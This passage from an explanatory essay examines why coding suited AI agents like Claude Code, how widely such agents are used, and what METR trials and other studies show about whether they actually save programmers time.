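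Code suits language models well because programs, the commands that run them, and the error messages are all text. Software can also check the result without human judgment, which helps the agent during a task and, as the training experiments showed, provides a reward for reinforcement learning. By contrast, an agent that books travel can't find out whether the traveler liked the hotel until the trip is over.

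Mistakes in code are also easier to undo than a wrong payment or an email to the wrong person. Version control saves earlier versions of the code, so programmers can reverse a bad edit, and they were already reviewing each other's changes before agents existed.

The people who build agents are programmers too, so Cherny could try his prototype on his own work the same day and watch his colleagues try it on theirs the next. Cherny told Platformer that a coding product also helps Anthropic build better coding models and study safety, so it would have been worth building even for a modest number of customers.

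An agent with access to a terminal can move files, analyze data and control other programs as well as write code, which is how people came to use a coding tool to do their taxes. Coding may therefore have been the easiest way to give a model general tools and users who knew how to supervise it, rather than a special case.

Even here the success is uneven. Cherny says the model still makes mistakes on very large and complicated codebases, such as those of NASA and some other Anthropic customers. He is often quoted as saying that coding is solved, but he told Platformer that he meant the kind of coding he does, on fairly new and simple codebases.

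### How much people use coding agents

Claude Code accounted for 4% of all public commits (saved changes to a project) on GitHub by February 2026, a year after its release, according to *Head of Claude Code* in Lenny's Newsletter. Its number of daily users had doubled in the previous month. The percentage excludes private code, where most companies do their work, and counts a one-word correction the same as a new feature.

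Usage is much higher at Anthropic and among young start-ups. At an event for Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, Cherny asked a couple of hundred founders whether Claude Code wrote all of their code, and half raised their hands. Only one said a model wrote none of it. In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests came through Claude Tag, which lets people give Claude work from the chat program Slack.

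Fortune (2026) reports Cherny's claim that Claude Code writes all of Anthropic's code and that the company's code output had grown eightfold since the start of the year. Anthropic's post from the same period, *When AI Builds Itself*, puts the share at over 80% of the code the company accepted in May. These figures don't measure how much the company's products have improved.

Price hasn't deterred these users. In 2025 the average Claude Code user cost about $6 a day, Cursor charged $20 a month, and a few Anthropic employees ran up more than $1,000 in a day. A programmer's time is expensive enough to justify $6 if the agent saves even ten minutes, but it is harder to establish whether it does.

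### Whether coding agents save time

METR's trial from early 2025 is the best-known test of whether AI tools make programmers faster. According to Fortune, 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI tools for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

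The trial covered February to June 2025, the first months of Claude Code, and it tested AI tools in general rather than agents working alone. Its participants also had the least to gain, since someone who knows a codebase thoroughly can often make a change faster than explain it. Still, the result is a strong reason to be cautious about testimonials. If skilled people can misjudge their own work by almost 40 percentage points, then Dettmers, iximiuz and Anthropic's staff could too.

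METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. The blogger Philipp Dubach gives the results, with the range of values that the data leave plausible:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later experiment, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later experiment, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

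The later results come from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) considers them unreliable. More and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

Suppose a programmer has five tasks that take four hours each by hand and one hour with AI, and five more that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 15. If she keeps the first five out of the experiment because she doesn't want to do them by hand, METR measures no benefit. The true saving was therefore probably larger than the table suggests. Birchtree (2026) quotes METR's view that programmers are likely faster with AI in early 2026 than they were a year before, although METR's data are only very weak evidence for how much.

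Nobody refused to work without AutoGPT, but some people refused to work without these products. That doesn't show that the products save time, since people can be attached to a tool for other reasons, for instance because it makes the work less tiring. But the products work for these people by the definition at the start of this section.

METR then tried a cheaper method. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Depending on the person, the estimates came to about 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent. The person with the highest ratio averaged more than two agents running at once, while the others mostly ran one.

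METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit, for good reasons. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own, and usually too high. People also give agents jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests from one employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. The ratio applies only to hours spent with Claude Code. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall, even if every extra task is worth doing.

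In early 2026, technical workers told METR that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. Given the 2025 trial, these self-reported estimates need independent support.

Counts of finished work provide some evidence of agents' effect without relying on anyone's memory. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found pull requests at 2.09 times their baseline. But agents make it easy to submit many small changes, and a reviewer still has to read each one, so twice as many pull requests needn't mean twice as much useful software.

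Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't increase to match. At the upper end, that is more than twice as much activity per release. Some of the extra work may have improved existing software without adding releases or downloads, but much of it probably waited for review or went into programs that few people wanted. An agent can write a feature in minutes, but people still have to decide whether it is worth having. Wu told Latent Space that she wants to measure how many features engineers wouldn't have built without Claude Code, but that wouldn't measure whether anyone uses them.
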